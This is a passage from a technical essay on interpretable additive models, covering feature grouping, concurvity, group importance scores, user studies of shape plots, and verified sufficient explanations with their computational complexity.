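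A group curve also follows only one path through the group's inputs. For example, a sub-network might compute x₁ − x₂ for two features that are on the same scale and usually rise and fall together. The direction of greatest variation raises both features equally, so their difference stays constant along this path and the group's curve is flat, even though changing either feature alone would change the output. The curve leaves out the case of a patient in whom one test rises and the other doesn't, which could be the case a doctor most wants to understand.

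Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call SuperMAN's importance scores "faithful by construction" because they are the actual values the model adds up. This is correct for group totals, since removing a group's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount, and no post-hoc method could describe the sum more accurately. The claim doesn't extend to the individual members of a group, because the model never adds a separate value for any of them to the score.

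The curves don't reliably measure importance. They correctly show how the output changes, because the other groups stay fixed, but a contribution is the group network's output at a point, not the change in output when a feature is perturbed. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues write that "perturbation effects align exactly with feature importance", but the group network in their own exclusive-or proof is a counterexample. It contributes 0 at (1,1), yet perturbing either feature from 1 to 0 changes the output by 1.

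### How well people read additive models

Counting these as losses assumes that people would have made good use of the separate curves, and experiments with users give some reason to doubt that. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, there were six problems for the eleven data scientists to find, including the planted age error. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today. Only three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, and only one noticed that a job category appeared under several names.

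Kaur and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 197 data scientists. Even with a tutorial, few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many trusted the tools too much and leaned towards deploying a model despite suspicious results. This happened even when the explanations had been manipulated to make no sense, though less often among experienced participants. An exact plot therefore doesn't guarantee that the reader understands the model.

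The number and shape of the plots also affect how hard a model is to read. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) measures the effort of reading an additive model in visual chunks. A curve counts as one chunk plus one for each turning point. Abdul and colleagues set separate weights for straight lines and bars by timing how long people took to read them. The total load is the sum over all displayed features, so seventeen curves with three turning points each would come to 68 chunks.

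Their method, COGAM, reduces this load by smoothing some curves, straightening others and dropping the least useful features. In an experiment with 398 users, Abdul and colleagues compared it with a full additive model and a sparse linear one. They found that COGAM could lower the load without losing accuracy, or raise accuracy without adding to the load. According to *Human-centred explainable AI*, NUS Computing's account of the project, the tests also covered how well people remembered an explanation and applied it to new cases.

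*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 57 participants rated the mental effort of reading single plots on a scale from 1 to 9. Another 26 people were excluded because they did not answer all five questions of a chart-reading test correctly. The plots showed 144 curves from three kinds of additive model trained on 20 real datasets, and each curve received at least 12 ratings. The number of kinks, meaning local peaks and troughs, explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings.

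That figure measures perceived effort, not understanding. Kruschel and colleagues also removed all context from the plots so that only their shape would matter, whereas a doctor reading a blood pressure curve can draw on medical knowledge. The figure still suggests that jagged curves are harder to read, so a modeller who keeps features separate should also keep their curves smooth.

All three experiments used plots of single features, so none tested heatmaps or groups of three or more features. COGAM's formula does not cover heatmaps either. A heatmap with ten rows would count as at least ten chunks if people read each row as a curve, but they may take in a simple pattern at a glance.

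Grouping could make a model easier to use, since it reduces SuperMAN's 17 tests to seven totals. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found models with few features easier to simulate, and in which too much transparency could lead them to follow a model's mistakes because they had too much information to process. But the simpler models in that experiment had fewer features, whereas SuperMAN's seven totals still depend on all 17 tests. To test the effect of grouping directly, researchers could give doctors the grouped and ungrouped versions of one model, plant an error like the false ages in both, and count how many doctors find it in each.

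## Correlated features and the importance of groups

When features share one sub-network, the reader loses their separate curves, but those curves are not always informative. When features are correlated, very different sets of curves can produce the same predictions, and a group's total can be more trustworthy than its members' individual curves.

### Two copies of one feature

Suppose two sensors record the same temperature, as x₁ and x₂, and the outcome equals that temperature. An additive model could predict the outcome with 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ or with 5x₁ − 4x₂. Because x₁ always equals x₂, both sums are correct, and more data of the same kind would not favour either.

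| Model | Contribution of x₁ when both sensors read 2 | Contribution of x₂ when both read 2 | Score when both read 2 | Score if the second sensor drifts to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | +10 | −8 | 2 | −2 |

Each set of curves describes its own model exactly, but someone who saw only the second set would think that a high reading on the second sensor lowers the outcome. The models also give different predictions as soon as one sensor drifts.

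Statisticians call this problem concurvity: other features' functions can imitate a function of one feature. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define the perfect case as one in which some functions g₁ to gₙ and a constant c, not all zero, satisfy

c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ) = 0 for every case in the data

Adding any multiple of this sum to a model changes its curves but not its predictions. For the two sensors, x₁ − x₂ = 0, and adding 4.5 times this to 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ gives 5x₁ − 4x₂. In real data the sum is usually only close to zero, so the models differ slightly in accuracy, and noise in the data or the random starting weights can determine which one training produces.

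Correlations between the raw features can miss concurvity. If x₁ is symmetric around zero and x₂ is its absolute value, their correlation is zero, but a model can compute |x₁| from either feature.

Flexible models are more prone to the problem. Siems and colleagues show this with NeuralProphet, a forecasting model that adds a daily and a weekly pattern, each built from waves. By default, the weekly pattern has three waves, which repeat one, two and three times a week. With 400 waves in each pattern, the fit improves, but the seventh weekly wave repeats once a day and can replace the first daily one. The two patterns then contain large, rapid swings that cancel each other.

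*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes concurvity in the population from concurvity in the sample. If one feature is a function of another in the population, collecting more cases does not help. In a sample, a flexible model can produce concurvity even when the features are unrelated. For example, if 50 patients all differ in age and in heart rate, a sufficiently jagged age curve can take any 50 values, so it can match any heart-rate curve on those patients. More patients can remove this ambiguity, but a more flexible model needs a larger sample.

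### A penalty on correlated contributions

Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training error of a neural additive model:

λ × average over all pairs of features of | correlation between fⱼ(xⱼ) and fₖ(xₖ) |

The penalty applies to the contributions, not the raw features, and λ sets its strength. If the three correlations among three contributions are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.1, the average of their absolute values is 0.4. The penalty uses absolute values because contributions that cancel, such as 5x and −4x, have a correlation of −1, which would otherwise lower the penalty.

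Siems and colleagues first tested the penalty on two features, only one of which affected the outcome, and trained 40 models for each setting. When the features were identical, models without the penalty used both, while models with it relied mainly on one or the other. When the correlation was 0.9, the penalised models were more likely to rely on the feature that affected the outcome. When the features were independent, the penalty made little difference.

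On the California housing data, Siems and colleagues trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without. Without the penalty, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. The penalty made both contributions small and hardly changed the curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features. The average correlation between contributions fell from about 0.2 to 0.05. The curves were clearer, but the loss of accuracy was considerable, with RMSE rising by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. On the Adult income data, the contributions were nearly uncorrelated even without the penalty, so there was less reason to use it.

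Siems and colleagues measure a feature's importance by the average distance of its contribution from the mean contribution. The penalty also made this importance more consistent between training runs for most features. For strongly correlated features such as longitude and latitude, however, the importances formed two clusters, because some runs relied more on one feature and some on the other. A single model would therefore show one feature as clearly more important, but another run might reverse the order.

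Siems and colleagues prove that perfect concurvity cannot occur among functions whose contributions are all uncorrelated. If such contributions added up to a constant, the covariance of that constant with any one contribution would equal that contribution's variance. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so the variance would have to be zero. Even so, the model may not be unique. If x₁ and x₂ come from identical sensors, a model that relies on x₁ and one that relies on x₂ can both satisfy the penalty and predict equally well.

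### Clear curves that are still misleading

Zhang and colleagues list several ways an additive model's curves can fail to show the underlying relationships. The simplest is that a constant can be moved from one curve to another, which centring the curves fixes. They support their other objections with small artificial examples.

One example has seven features, and the outcome depends directly on three of them, x₁, x₅ and x₆. But x₅ is x₃² plus a little noise, so a curve for x₃ can replace the one for x₅. Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models on different subsets, five times each:

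| Features in the model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| all seven | 0.521 ± 0.010 |
| x₁, x₅, x₆ | 0.528 ± 0.012 |
| x₁, x₃, x₆ | 0.539 ± 0.009 |

The noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, so all three models have close to the lowest possible error. Accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer x₅ to x₃.

Siems and colleagues had tested their concurvity penalty on the same example. Without it, the three most important features in the best-fitting model were x₁, x₆ and x₄. With it, they were the correct three, x₁, x₆ and x₅, and the share of variation explained fell only from 80.8% to 79.3%. An ordinary L1 penalty, which shrinks contributions regardless of how correlated the features are, also produced the correct three. However, with the concurvity penalty, the importance of x₂, which has no direct effect on the outcome, rose from 0.053 to 0.070.

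Zhang and colleagues also object that uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other. For example, if x is symmetric around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x². They trained models on min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, with features correlated at 0.9, and gradually raised the penalty. The contributions became less correlated but kept a nonlinear relationship, so a reader still could not separate the two effects. Siems and colleagues' own test with a feature and its absolute value had a similar result. The penalty reduced the correlation between the contributions from 0.92 to −0.03, but one contribution was still roughly the absolute value of the other.

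These examples prove that the problems can occur, but they don't establish how often. By contrast, Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, compared several quite different ways of fitting an additive model and found that those that converged agreed on the shape functions. Zhang and colleagues say that one model with predictable behaviour may be enough for automating a decision, but they recommend showing experts several models that predict about equally well when the goal is to learn about the data.

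A feature's curve can mislead even when it is the only correct one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model subtracts the part of the reading that age explains. If the reading is y + d, where d is the normal level for the patient's age and y is the excess related to the disease, the best score is (y + d) − d = y. The age curve therefore slopes downwards, which a doctor could take to mean that age protects against the disease. Age is a suppressor in this example, meaning a feature that carries no information about the outcome by itself but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

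Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, propose checking each feature with

covariance of its contribution with the score ÷ variance of the score

For blood pressure this is 1, and for age it is 0, because −d is unrelated to y. Their method, PatternGAM, then rescales each curve by fitting it to the outcome on its own, which flattens the age curve. In a model of hospital deaths, Clark and colleagues found a suppressor with no information about mortality and another feature whose effect in the model was opposite to its own association with death. The original curves are still needed to check the model, since a wrongly recorded age would change the score. The corrected curves are better for learning which features are associated with the disease. The sum of the two contributions, y, has a clear medical meaning that neither has alone.

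### Scoring a group in a trained model

Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2026), in *The most important features in generalized additive models might be groups*, use such sums to measure the importance of a group G. Their score, which they first proposed in a 2025 preprint, is

I(G) = average over the training cases of | sum of the contributions of the terms in G |

A single feature's importance is the average absolute value of its centred contribution. For a group, we first add the features' centred contributions and then take the average absolute value, so opposite effects cancel. Suppose the centred sensor temperature is always 1 or −1. The sensors' individual importances are 0.5 and 0.5 in the first model and 5 and 4 in the second, but their importance as a group is 1 in both. Concurvity within a group therefore does not affect the group's importance, as long as the group contains all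 the features that can substitute for each other.

The calculation needs no retraining and only a few additions per case. On most of seven public datasets, it was about ten times faster than two alternatives, one that shuffles a group's values and one based on Shapley values. The groups can overlap, and a user can change them at any time. But the scores are not additive. A group's importance is at most the sum of its members' importances, and it can be lower than that of a single member. In unusual cases, a group's importance can exceed that of all the terms together, so it cannot be read as a percentage of the total.

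InterpretML's *Group Importances* applies the method to an EBM that predicts income from the Adult data. Five features (marital status, relationship, race, gender and native country) have a joint importance of 1.28, compared with 0.85 for age, the most important single feature. The five separate importances add up to 1.57, so the features' contributions partly cancel. The two education features, which record much the same information, have importances of 0.11 and 0.43 separately and 0.51 together, so their contributions mostly have the same sign. The software draws no curve for a group, but each feature's own curve is still available.

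An interaction counts toward a group's importance only if the user includes its term in the group. When the outcome is the exclusive-or of two features, all the importance lies in the pair's term. In the Adult model, seven of the 13 pairs combine one of the five social features with a feature outside the group, such as race with age. The group's score of 1.28 leaves out all seven, and no rule determines which group they belong to.

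### Artificial data

Bosschieter and colleagues tested the measure on artificial datasets with a million cases and two features, x and z, between 0 and 10:

- When z was a copy of x and the outcome depended on whether x plus some noise exceeded 5, the EBM gave each feature half of the effect. The group's importance was twice that of either feature.
- When x and z were independent and the outcome was 1 if x was larger than z, the two curves had opposite slopes. The group was slightly more important than either feature but far less important than their sum.
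- When z stayed close to x and the outcome was again 1 if x was larger, the contributions nearly cancelled in most cases. The group was less important than either feature alone.

A simple calculation with linear contributions gives the same pattern. If the contributions are x − 5 and 5 − z, each has an average size of 2.5. Their sum, x − z, has an average size of about 3.3 if the features are independent, but only 1 if z is x plus a random number between −2 and 2.

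A group with a low score can still be essential. In the last result, x and z together determine the outcome completely, so a model without them could only guess. A low score can also mean that the model has missed an effect. In an even more extreme case, with z always 0.1 above or below x, Bosschieter and colleagues found a group importance close to zero. They suspect that the EBM's default of 256 intervals per feature was too coarse to capture such small differences, and using 4,096 intervals recovered more of the expected curve.

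The equal split between copies depends on how the EBM is trained. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the algorithm takes the features in turn to reduce the effects of correlation. Default settings introduced in February 2024 can also change the learned curves, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*. The training method, rather than the data, determines whether the effect is shared between two copies, as in the EBM, or one copy is favoured, as with the penalty of Siems and colleagues.

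### Depression symptoms and hip replacements

The first real test used data from 1,396 visits by 521 people aged 12 to 18. Bosschieter and colleagues trained an EBM to identify negative valence, a measure of fear, anxiety, sadness and loss that serves as a sign of depression. Negative valence was present at 6% of visits. The model had 154 features in nine groups, including sleep, personality, and life events and trauma. Its AUC was 0.874.

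Emotional stability was the most important single feature, but five of the nine groups scored higher. The life events and trauma group ranked first, although only five of its features were among the top 20. Many of its features, such as counts of different kinds of stressful event, are strongly correlated, so each receives a small share of a large joint effect. A reader who looked only at the ranking of single features could easily have overlooked this group.

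Comparing groups with single features favours the groups, however, since they contain 17 features on average. The order of the top two groups, life events and personality, was also uncertain, as their ranks did not differ significantly across ten splits of the data (p = 0.64). The Shapley-based method ranked the same three groups at the top, while two methods based on shuffling ranked neuropsychological tests fifth and seventh instead of third.

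A model trained on only the top three groups predicted almost as well as one trained on all nine, even though the other six had substantial importance in the full model. Group importance therefore measures how much a model uses a group, not how much less accurate the model would be if trained without it.

The second test concerned deaths within 90 days of a hip replacement among 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. The EBM reached an AUC of 0.76. Bosschieter and colleagues grouped the features describing a patient's neighbourhood, such as median income, education, internet access and the share of people living alone. This group was about eight times as important as race and more important than age and sex combined.

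The result is a good reason to look at neighbourhood features together, but it is weaker evidence about what affects survival. Only about 300 patients (0.3%) died, so the curves may be imprecise. Errors in several curves can also add to a group's measured importance. The neighbourhood figures come from postcodes, not from individual patients, and Bosschieter and colleagues stress that the importances describe the model, not causes.

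### Adding up terms or sharing a sub-network

Bosschieter and colleagues form groups very differently from models such as SuperMAN, where the features of a group enter one network:

| | Adding up terms after training | One shared sub-network |
|---|---|---|
| Curves of the members | kept | lost |
| Interactions within the group | only those that already have a term | any that the network can learn |
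| Effect on predictions | none | can improve or worsen them |
| Changing the groups | possible at any time | requires retraining |

Correlation alone is a reason to report the sum of the features' terms, but not to make the features share a sub-network. Two identical temperature sensors are perfectly correlated, and an additive model predicts the temperature from them without error. By contrast, exclusive-or needs a shared term even when its two features are independent. If several blood tests rise and fall together but do not interact, a hospital loses no accuracy by keeping a separate curve for each test. It can report the group's total next to the curves and warn readers not to rely on them individually.

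A shared sub-network is appropriate when the features interact, curves and heatmaps cannot capture the interaction, and the grouped model predicts clearly better on new data. Grouping also loses little interpretability when the individual features mean nothing to a reader. The decision is hardest when features are both correlated and suspected of interacting. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, the interaction x₁x₂ is close to x₁², which a single curve can represent. The data then contain few cases where the features differ, so it is hard to tell whether they need a shared network, and hard for such a network to learn what happens in those cases.

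A shared sub-network removes the ambiguity only among the features in its group. If two groups carry overlapping information, their totals can swap, as the two sensors' curves did. The penalty of Siems and colleagues could in principle also apply to group totals, because it requires only contributions that training can adjust. They suggested extending it to pairs but did not test this.

Sometimes the way data is collected or sold determines the groups. Bosschieter and colleagues mention laboratory tests that return several values at once, questionnaires, and datasets that a company can only buy whole. Group importance gives a quick first ranking in such cases. Before dropping a questionnaire, though, a clinic should retrain the model without it, because the remaining features may supply the same information.

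As a possible middle way, Di Cecco describes training an ordinary network with a penalty on mixed differences, which are zero when features do not interact. A version of this penalty could discourage interactions between chosen groups while allowing them within each group. Its strength would control how strictly the groups stay separate, but Di Cecco leaves a systematic study of this version to future work.

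## Proving which features were enough for a prediction

Most of the losses described so far concern what a person can read from a model. Grouping features also makes it harder for a computer to prove which features were enough to determine a prediction, and researchers can state this as a theorem.

### Sufficient explanations

Suppose a journal's automatic system rejects a paper, and the editor explains that the system would have rejected any paper with more than 10 pages and type smaller than 11 points. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* to introduce the sufficient reason, also called a sufficient explanation. This is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In practice, the guarantee usually holds only while the other features stay within a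 set range around their actual values.

The full set of features is always a sufficient explanation, so only smaller sets are informative. The invented intensive-care patient has a score of −1.0, and the model predicts survival because the score is below 0. Suppose the model also uses temperature, and that within the allowed range age could raise the score by at most 0.9, heart rate by 0.4, blood pressure by 0.3 and temperature by 0.2. The prediction holds as long as the features that vary can raise the score by less than 1.0 in total. Heart rate, blood pressure and temperature can raise it by only 0.9 together, so age alone is a sufficient explanation.

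A greedy search can miss this answer. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If it frees age first, only 0.1 of the margin remains, which is too little to free any other feature, so heart rate, blood pressure and temperature stay fixed. This set is subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature would make it insufficient, but it is three times as large as the smallest sufficient set.

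### How a verifier proves a bound

Neural network verification proves a statement about every input in a range, such as a limit on how far a feature can raise the score. Trying many values of the feature could miss a narrow spike between two samples. A verifier calculates limits for each unit, layer by layer.

For example, suppose the verifier must prove that a sub-network computing 2 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never has a negative output for x between 0 and 1. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at least 2 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. This limit is too loose to prove the claim, because it combines values that the two units take at different x. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.5 and proves the claim for each half. For x up to 0.5, the second unit is 0, so the output is at least 0. For x above 0.5, the first unit is at least 0.5, so the output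 is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Real verifiers compute tighter bounds but alternate between bounding and splitting in much the same way. They can also find a counterexample, or run out of time because the number of splits can grow very quickly. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every instance.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a comparison of 13 verification tools. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150 and a timeout scored zero. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is also the verifier used in the experiments below. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. They point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a case extremely close to the decision boundary can get a different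 prediction when the network runs.

### Why single-feature models make the search easy

In a neural additive model, each feature has its own worst-case effect, which does not depend on what the other features do. To find the smallest explanation, it is enough to rank the features by this effect and free them from the smallest upwards until the margin runs out. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turned this into a procedure:

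1. For each sub-network, use the verifier to enclose the worst-case output in an interval, and halve the interval with each further query.
2. Stop when the intervals give a clear ranking of the features.
3. Find the shortest sufficient list at the top of the ranking, again by halving.

With 30 features, the third step takes about five queries on the whole model. A greedy search takes 30, and an exhaustive search for the smallest explanation of an unrestricted network might have to check over a billion sets of features. The first step needs more queries, but they run on small networks with one input and can run in parallel. The number of these queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Near-ties between features require high precision, but Bassan and colleagues prove that even then the total number of queries is at most proportional to the number of bits that store the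 model's weights.

Each query can still be hard in theory. The same proof constructs a one-input network that treats the binary digits of its input as a list of yes/no variables, so a single number can encode a logic puzzle. But if every feature can take only a few values, a computer can evaluate each curve at every value. *Additive Models Explained* proves that the smallest explanation is then quick to find for any additive model with single-feature terms. Cutting continuous features into intervals before training therefore makes these proofs much faster to compute.

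On breast-cancer data with 30 features, the procedure of Bassan and colleagues found explanations with 4.0 features on average in 36 seconds. A greedy search in a fixed order took 635 seconds and ended with 16.6 features. On the HELOC credit dataset, the procedure's explanations had 5.6 features, compared with 15.6 for the greedy search, but it took 318 seconds rather than 146.

Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took five to seven seconds and produced even smaller explanations, but only 25% of them on HELOC and 31% on another credit dataset passed verification. A curve plotted from samples may be enough to read a model, but it does not prove that a set of features is sufficient.

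### What interactions do to the search

When features share a sub-network, the effect of freeing one can depend on which others are free, and a ranking of single features can't capture this dependence. For example, a sub-network that computes the AND of two binary features contributes 0 when both are 0. Freeing either feature alone changes nothing, but freeing both can raise the contribution to 1.

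Refaeli and colleagues prove that grouping features makes the search harder. Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even when groups are capped at a certain fixed size. Barceló and colleagues had proved the same hardness result for unrestricted networks.

The name Σ₂ᵖ refers to two nested questions. An NP problem is to decide whether something exists that is quick to check. For example, "Is there an input in this range that changes the prediction?" is an NP problem because anyone given such an input can run the model on it. For explanations, the question is whether there is a set of at most, say, five features such that the prediction stays the same for every value of the others. Even checking a proposed set is a verification problem. Σ₂ᵖ contains the questions of this "there is a set such that for every value" form. Barceló and colleagues describe it as the class of problems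 that could be solved in NP given instant answers to other NP problems.

Under standard assumptions, no method can solve every such problem with a number of verification queries that is polynomial in the model's size. Refaeli and colleagues refer to exponentially many queries, which is a slightly stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem also does not identify a sufficient group size, so whether pairs are large enough remains open.

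The proof translates a logic problem into an additive model. The problem involves a formula made of short lists of conditions, such as "x₁ = 1, x₄ = 0 and x₇ = 1". The formula is true if all the conditions on at least one list hold. Each list becomes a group that contributes 1 when its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With a constant of −½, the model predicts yes exactly when the formula is true, so finding its smallest sufficient explanation solves the logic problem.

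The proof as written has a small error, because it requires every list to be short but also needs one list that mentions every feature. Both are possible only if there are very few features. The theorem probably still holds, because single-feature terms can replace the long list. The score can be n points for every short list that holds, where n is the number of features, minus one point for every feature that differs from the case being explained. This score is at least 0 exactly when a short list holds or nothing has changed, as the proof needs. The proof still depends on a hardness result for the logic problem that Refaeli and colleagues take from elsewhere.

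The theorem concerns only computational complexity. Barceló and colleagues stress that they do not consider complexity the definitive measure of interpretability, and a person might find a model's heatmaps perfectly clear even if the model is computationally hard to explain in theory.

### Letting each group have its own worst case

Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around the theorem. One is to demand a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. Their example has three yes/no features and two overlapping groups, {1,2} and {2,3}. The case is (1,0,1), and the proposed explanation fixes features 1 and 3, so only feature 2 can change:

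| Feature 2 | Contribution of {1,2} | Contribution of {2,3} | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (actual value) | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| 1 | +3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 either way, so features 1 and 3 are a sufficient explanation. Strong sufficiency allows each group to use a different value for feature 2. In the worst case, the first group uses 0 and the second uses 1, for a score of −2 − 2 = −4. The explanation fails this test, even though feature 2 could not be both 0 and 1 in any real case.

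Every strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, because real cases are among the combinations that the test covers. The reverse does not hold, so this method can return a larger set than necessary. Its advantage is that the groups' worst-case losses can again be added, because each group has one maximum loss for each choice of free features within it. An explanation is strongly sufficient if these losses add up to no more than the margin. In the example, freeing feature 2 gives a maximum loss of 0 in the first group and 5 in the second, and the total of 5 exceeds the margin of 1.

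The algorithm never needs the exact losses:

1. Use the verifier to find a lower and an upper limit for each loss.
2. Find the smallest explanation that fits the margin if every loss equals its upper limit. This explanation is certain to be valid.
3. Do the same with the lower limits. No valid explanation can be smaller than this result.
4. If the two explanations have the same size, return the first. Otherwise, halve the intervals and repeat from step 2.

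Steps 2 and 3 use an integer-programming solver, which searches for the best combination of yes/no choices under linear constraints. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the size of the model, but each round can still be slow because verification and integer programming are both hard problems.

### Merging groups that overlap

The second way around the theorem keeps the ordinary guarantee but restricts the model. It merges groups that share a feature, directly or through a chain. The groups {1,2}, {2,3} and {4,5} become two merged components, {1,2,3} and {4,5}. The model itself does not change. Its terms only go into different brackets:

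[f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃)] + f₄₅(x₄, x₅)

The verifier treats the sum within each bracket as one function, so a shared feature has the same value throughout. Different brackets share no features, so their worst cases can always occur together in a single input. Strong and ordinary sufficiency are therefore equivalent, and the same algorithm finds the smallest sufficient explanation of the original model. In the three-feature example, the merged score is 1 for both values of feature 2, so the explanation now passes the sufficiency check.

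The largest merged component determines how much computation is needed, because a component of s features has 2ˢ − 1 possible sets of free features, each with its own loss to bound. That is 15 sets for four features and 63 for six. In a model with all pairs of 22 features, every feature belongs to the same component, which has over four million sets. Strong sufficiency requires bounding only 715 losses for that model, three for each of the 231 pairs and one for each single feature.

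This is a reason to prefer small disjoint groups, apart from any concern about plots. Disjoint groups need no merging, so the amount of computation depends only on their size. When groups overlap, adding one pair can join two components and multiply the computation, even if that pair barely affects the predictions.

### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine tabular datasets, mostly allowing continuous features to move by a tenth of a standard deviation. They compared them with two greedy searches that used the same verifier. One tries to free features in a fixed order, and the other starts with those that affect the output least. For models of order two with small merged components, the average explanation contained the following percentages of the features:

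| Dataset | Features | Merged components | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | 19.5 | 25.7 | 23.7 |
| Bike Sharing | 12 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.7 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| California Housing | 8 | 15.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS | 13 | 19.7 | 31.5 | 23.7 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| German Credit | 20 | 31.3 | 66.3 | 54.8 |
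| Heart Disease | 13 | 18.9 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| HELOC | 22 | 21.1 | 55.2 | 62.3 |

A smallest explanation can't be larger than a greedy one for the same case, so only the size of the gap is informative. On HELOC, the smallest explanations had about 5 features, compared with 12 for the greedy ones. The greedy searches there took about 50 minutes per case on average, close to the one-hour limit, so unfinished searches may account for part of the gap. On California Housing, the greedy explanations were almost as small as the smallest ones and took 10 seconds to find instead of 50.

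Keeping the merged components small did not reduce accuracy much. Compared with models that included every pair, the resulting models were less accurate on only two of the nine datasets, California Housing (87.8% against 88.9%) and Bike Sharing (91.6% against 92.3%). They were more accurate on HELOC, at 74.1% against 72.5%.

Refaeli and colleagues tested strong sufficiency on the models with every feature pair, and the results were more mixed. Their method was the fastest on eight datasets but found the smallest explanations on only four. On Adult, VeriX+, a more efficient greedy search, produced explanations of practically the same size, though it took much longer and left more cases unsolved. An exhaustive search was feasible on the two datasets with eight features. The method's explanations on those datasets were about a quarter to a third larger than the true minimum, and on California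 Housing the exhaustive search was just as fast.

On Bike Sharing, Refaeli and colleagues also trained models with larger groups and larger merged components:

| Order | Limit on merged components | Accuracy | Features in explanation | Mean time, seconds | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.9163 | 2.82 | 243 | practically all |
| 3 | 5 | 0.9180 | 2.90 | 914 | practically all |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9295 | 3.37 | 3,501 | 1,096 of 3,450 |

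Going from order 2 to order 3 nearly quadrupled the explanation time and added only about six correct predictions among 3,476 test cases. Order 4 improved accuracy more, but over two thirds of the cases had no explanation within an hour, and those that did were probably easier. A single-feature model took under two seconds per case. If explanations can include more features than necessary, the model with every pair seems a better compromise than order 3. Its accuracy was 0.9232, and the method for strong sufficiency explained a case in about a minute, using four features on average.

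In these experiments, Refaeli and colleagues kept the components small by design. They also tested whether components would be small when the groups were chosen from data, using the search method from Sparse Interaction Additive Networks on the Diabetes and Heart Disease datasets. The largest merged components had three or four features, and the algorithm solved every case. However, both datasets are small, and the models were 2.6 and 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted networks that guided the search. In larger datasets with many interactions, more groups could merge.

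### What a certificate leaves out

Unlike a group's contribution, a sufficient explanation can identify individual features within the group. For example, if a model computes the exclusive-or of two grouped features, the smallest sufficient explanation at (1,1) contains both. The group's contribution at that point is 0, which wrongly suggests that neither feature matters. However, a sufficient explanation does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, by how much, or how it combines with the others.

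The model may still use a feature that an explanation leaves out. For one patient whom the model classified as free of heart disease, Refaeli and colleagues found a strongly sufficient explanation with five features: chest-pain type, resting electrocardiogram, angina during exercise, the slope of part of the electrocardiogram, and thalassaemia status. The greedy search returned eight, including sex and maximum heart rate but not thalassaemia status. Both sets guarantee the prediction. Refaeli and colleagues add that no explanation has four or fewer features, but their method rules out only strongly sufficient ones, so a smaller ordinary explanation could still exist.

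The guarantee also depends on how far the unfixed features are allowed to move. All five features in that explanation are categories. Measurements such as age and cholesterol could move by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is probably why none of them had to stay fixed. When Refaeli and colleagues let continuous features take any value between the lowest and highest in the training data, the average explanation for heart disease grew from about four of the 13 features to eight. With a narrow range, an explanation can even be empty. The breast-cancer explanations averaged 1.6% of the features, or less than half a feature per case, so for at least half of the patients the prediction held with no features fixed. An empty explanation is useful evidence that the prediction is stable, but it doesn't show a doctor what the prediction was based on.

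A range can also contain impossible cases, such as a total white-cell count lower than the count of one cell type. The guarantee covers these cases too, so an explanation may include features that matter only for patients who could not exist.

A patient may care more about what could change the result. A contrastive explanation is the smallest set of features whose change can flip the prediction. Refaeli and colleagues show that the method with merged components can also find these sets. Strong sufficiency does not work for contrastive explanations, because the groups' separate worst cases may require one feature to have two values at once, a change no patient could make.

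## Letting a feature's effect depend on context without fixed groups

When features share a sub-network, the model produces one number for the whole group. Some newer designs keep a separate contribution for every feature, as in a plain additive model, but let it change with the values of the other features, so nobody has to choose feature groups in advance. These designs still have to represent interactions between features, and they differ in which part of the model does this and how easily a person can inspect the interactions.

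### A drug that helps some patients and harms others

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk score from age and the dose of a drug (0, 1 or 2 units). Each unit lowers the score by 0.5 for patients under 65 and raises it by 0.5 for patients 65 or older. Age has no other effect, and half of the patients at every dose are under 65. A plain additive model can give the drug only one curve, the average of the two effects, which is flat. A reader would conclude that the drug does nothing, even though it changes the score of every patient who takes it.

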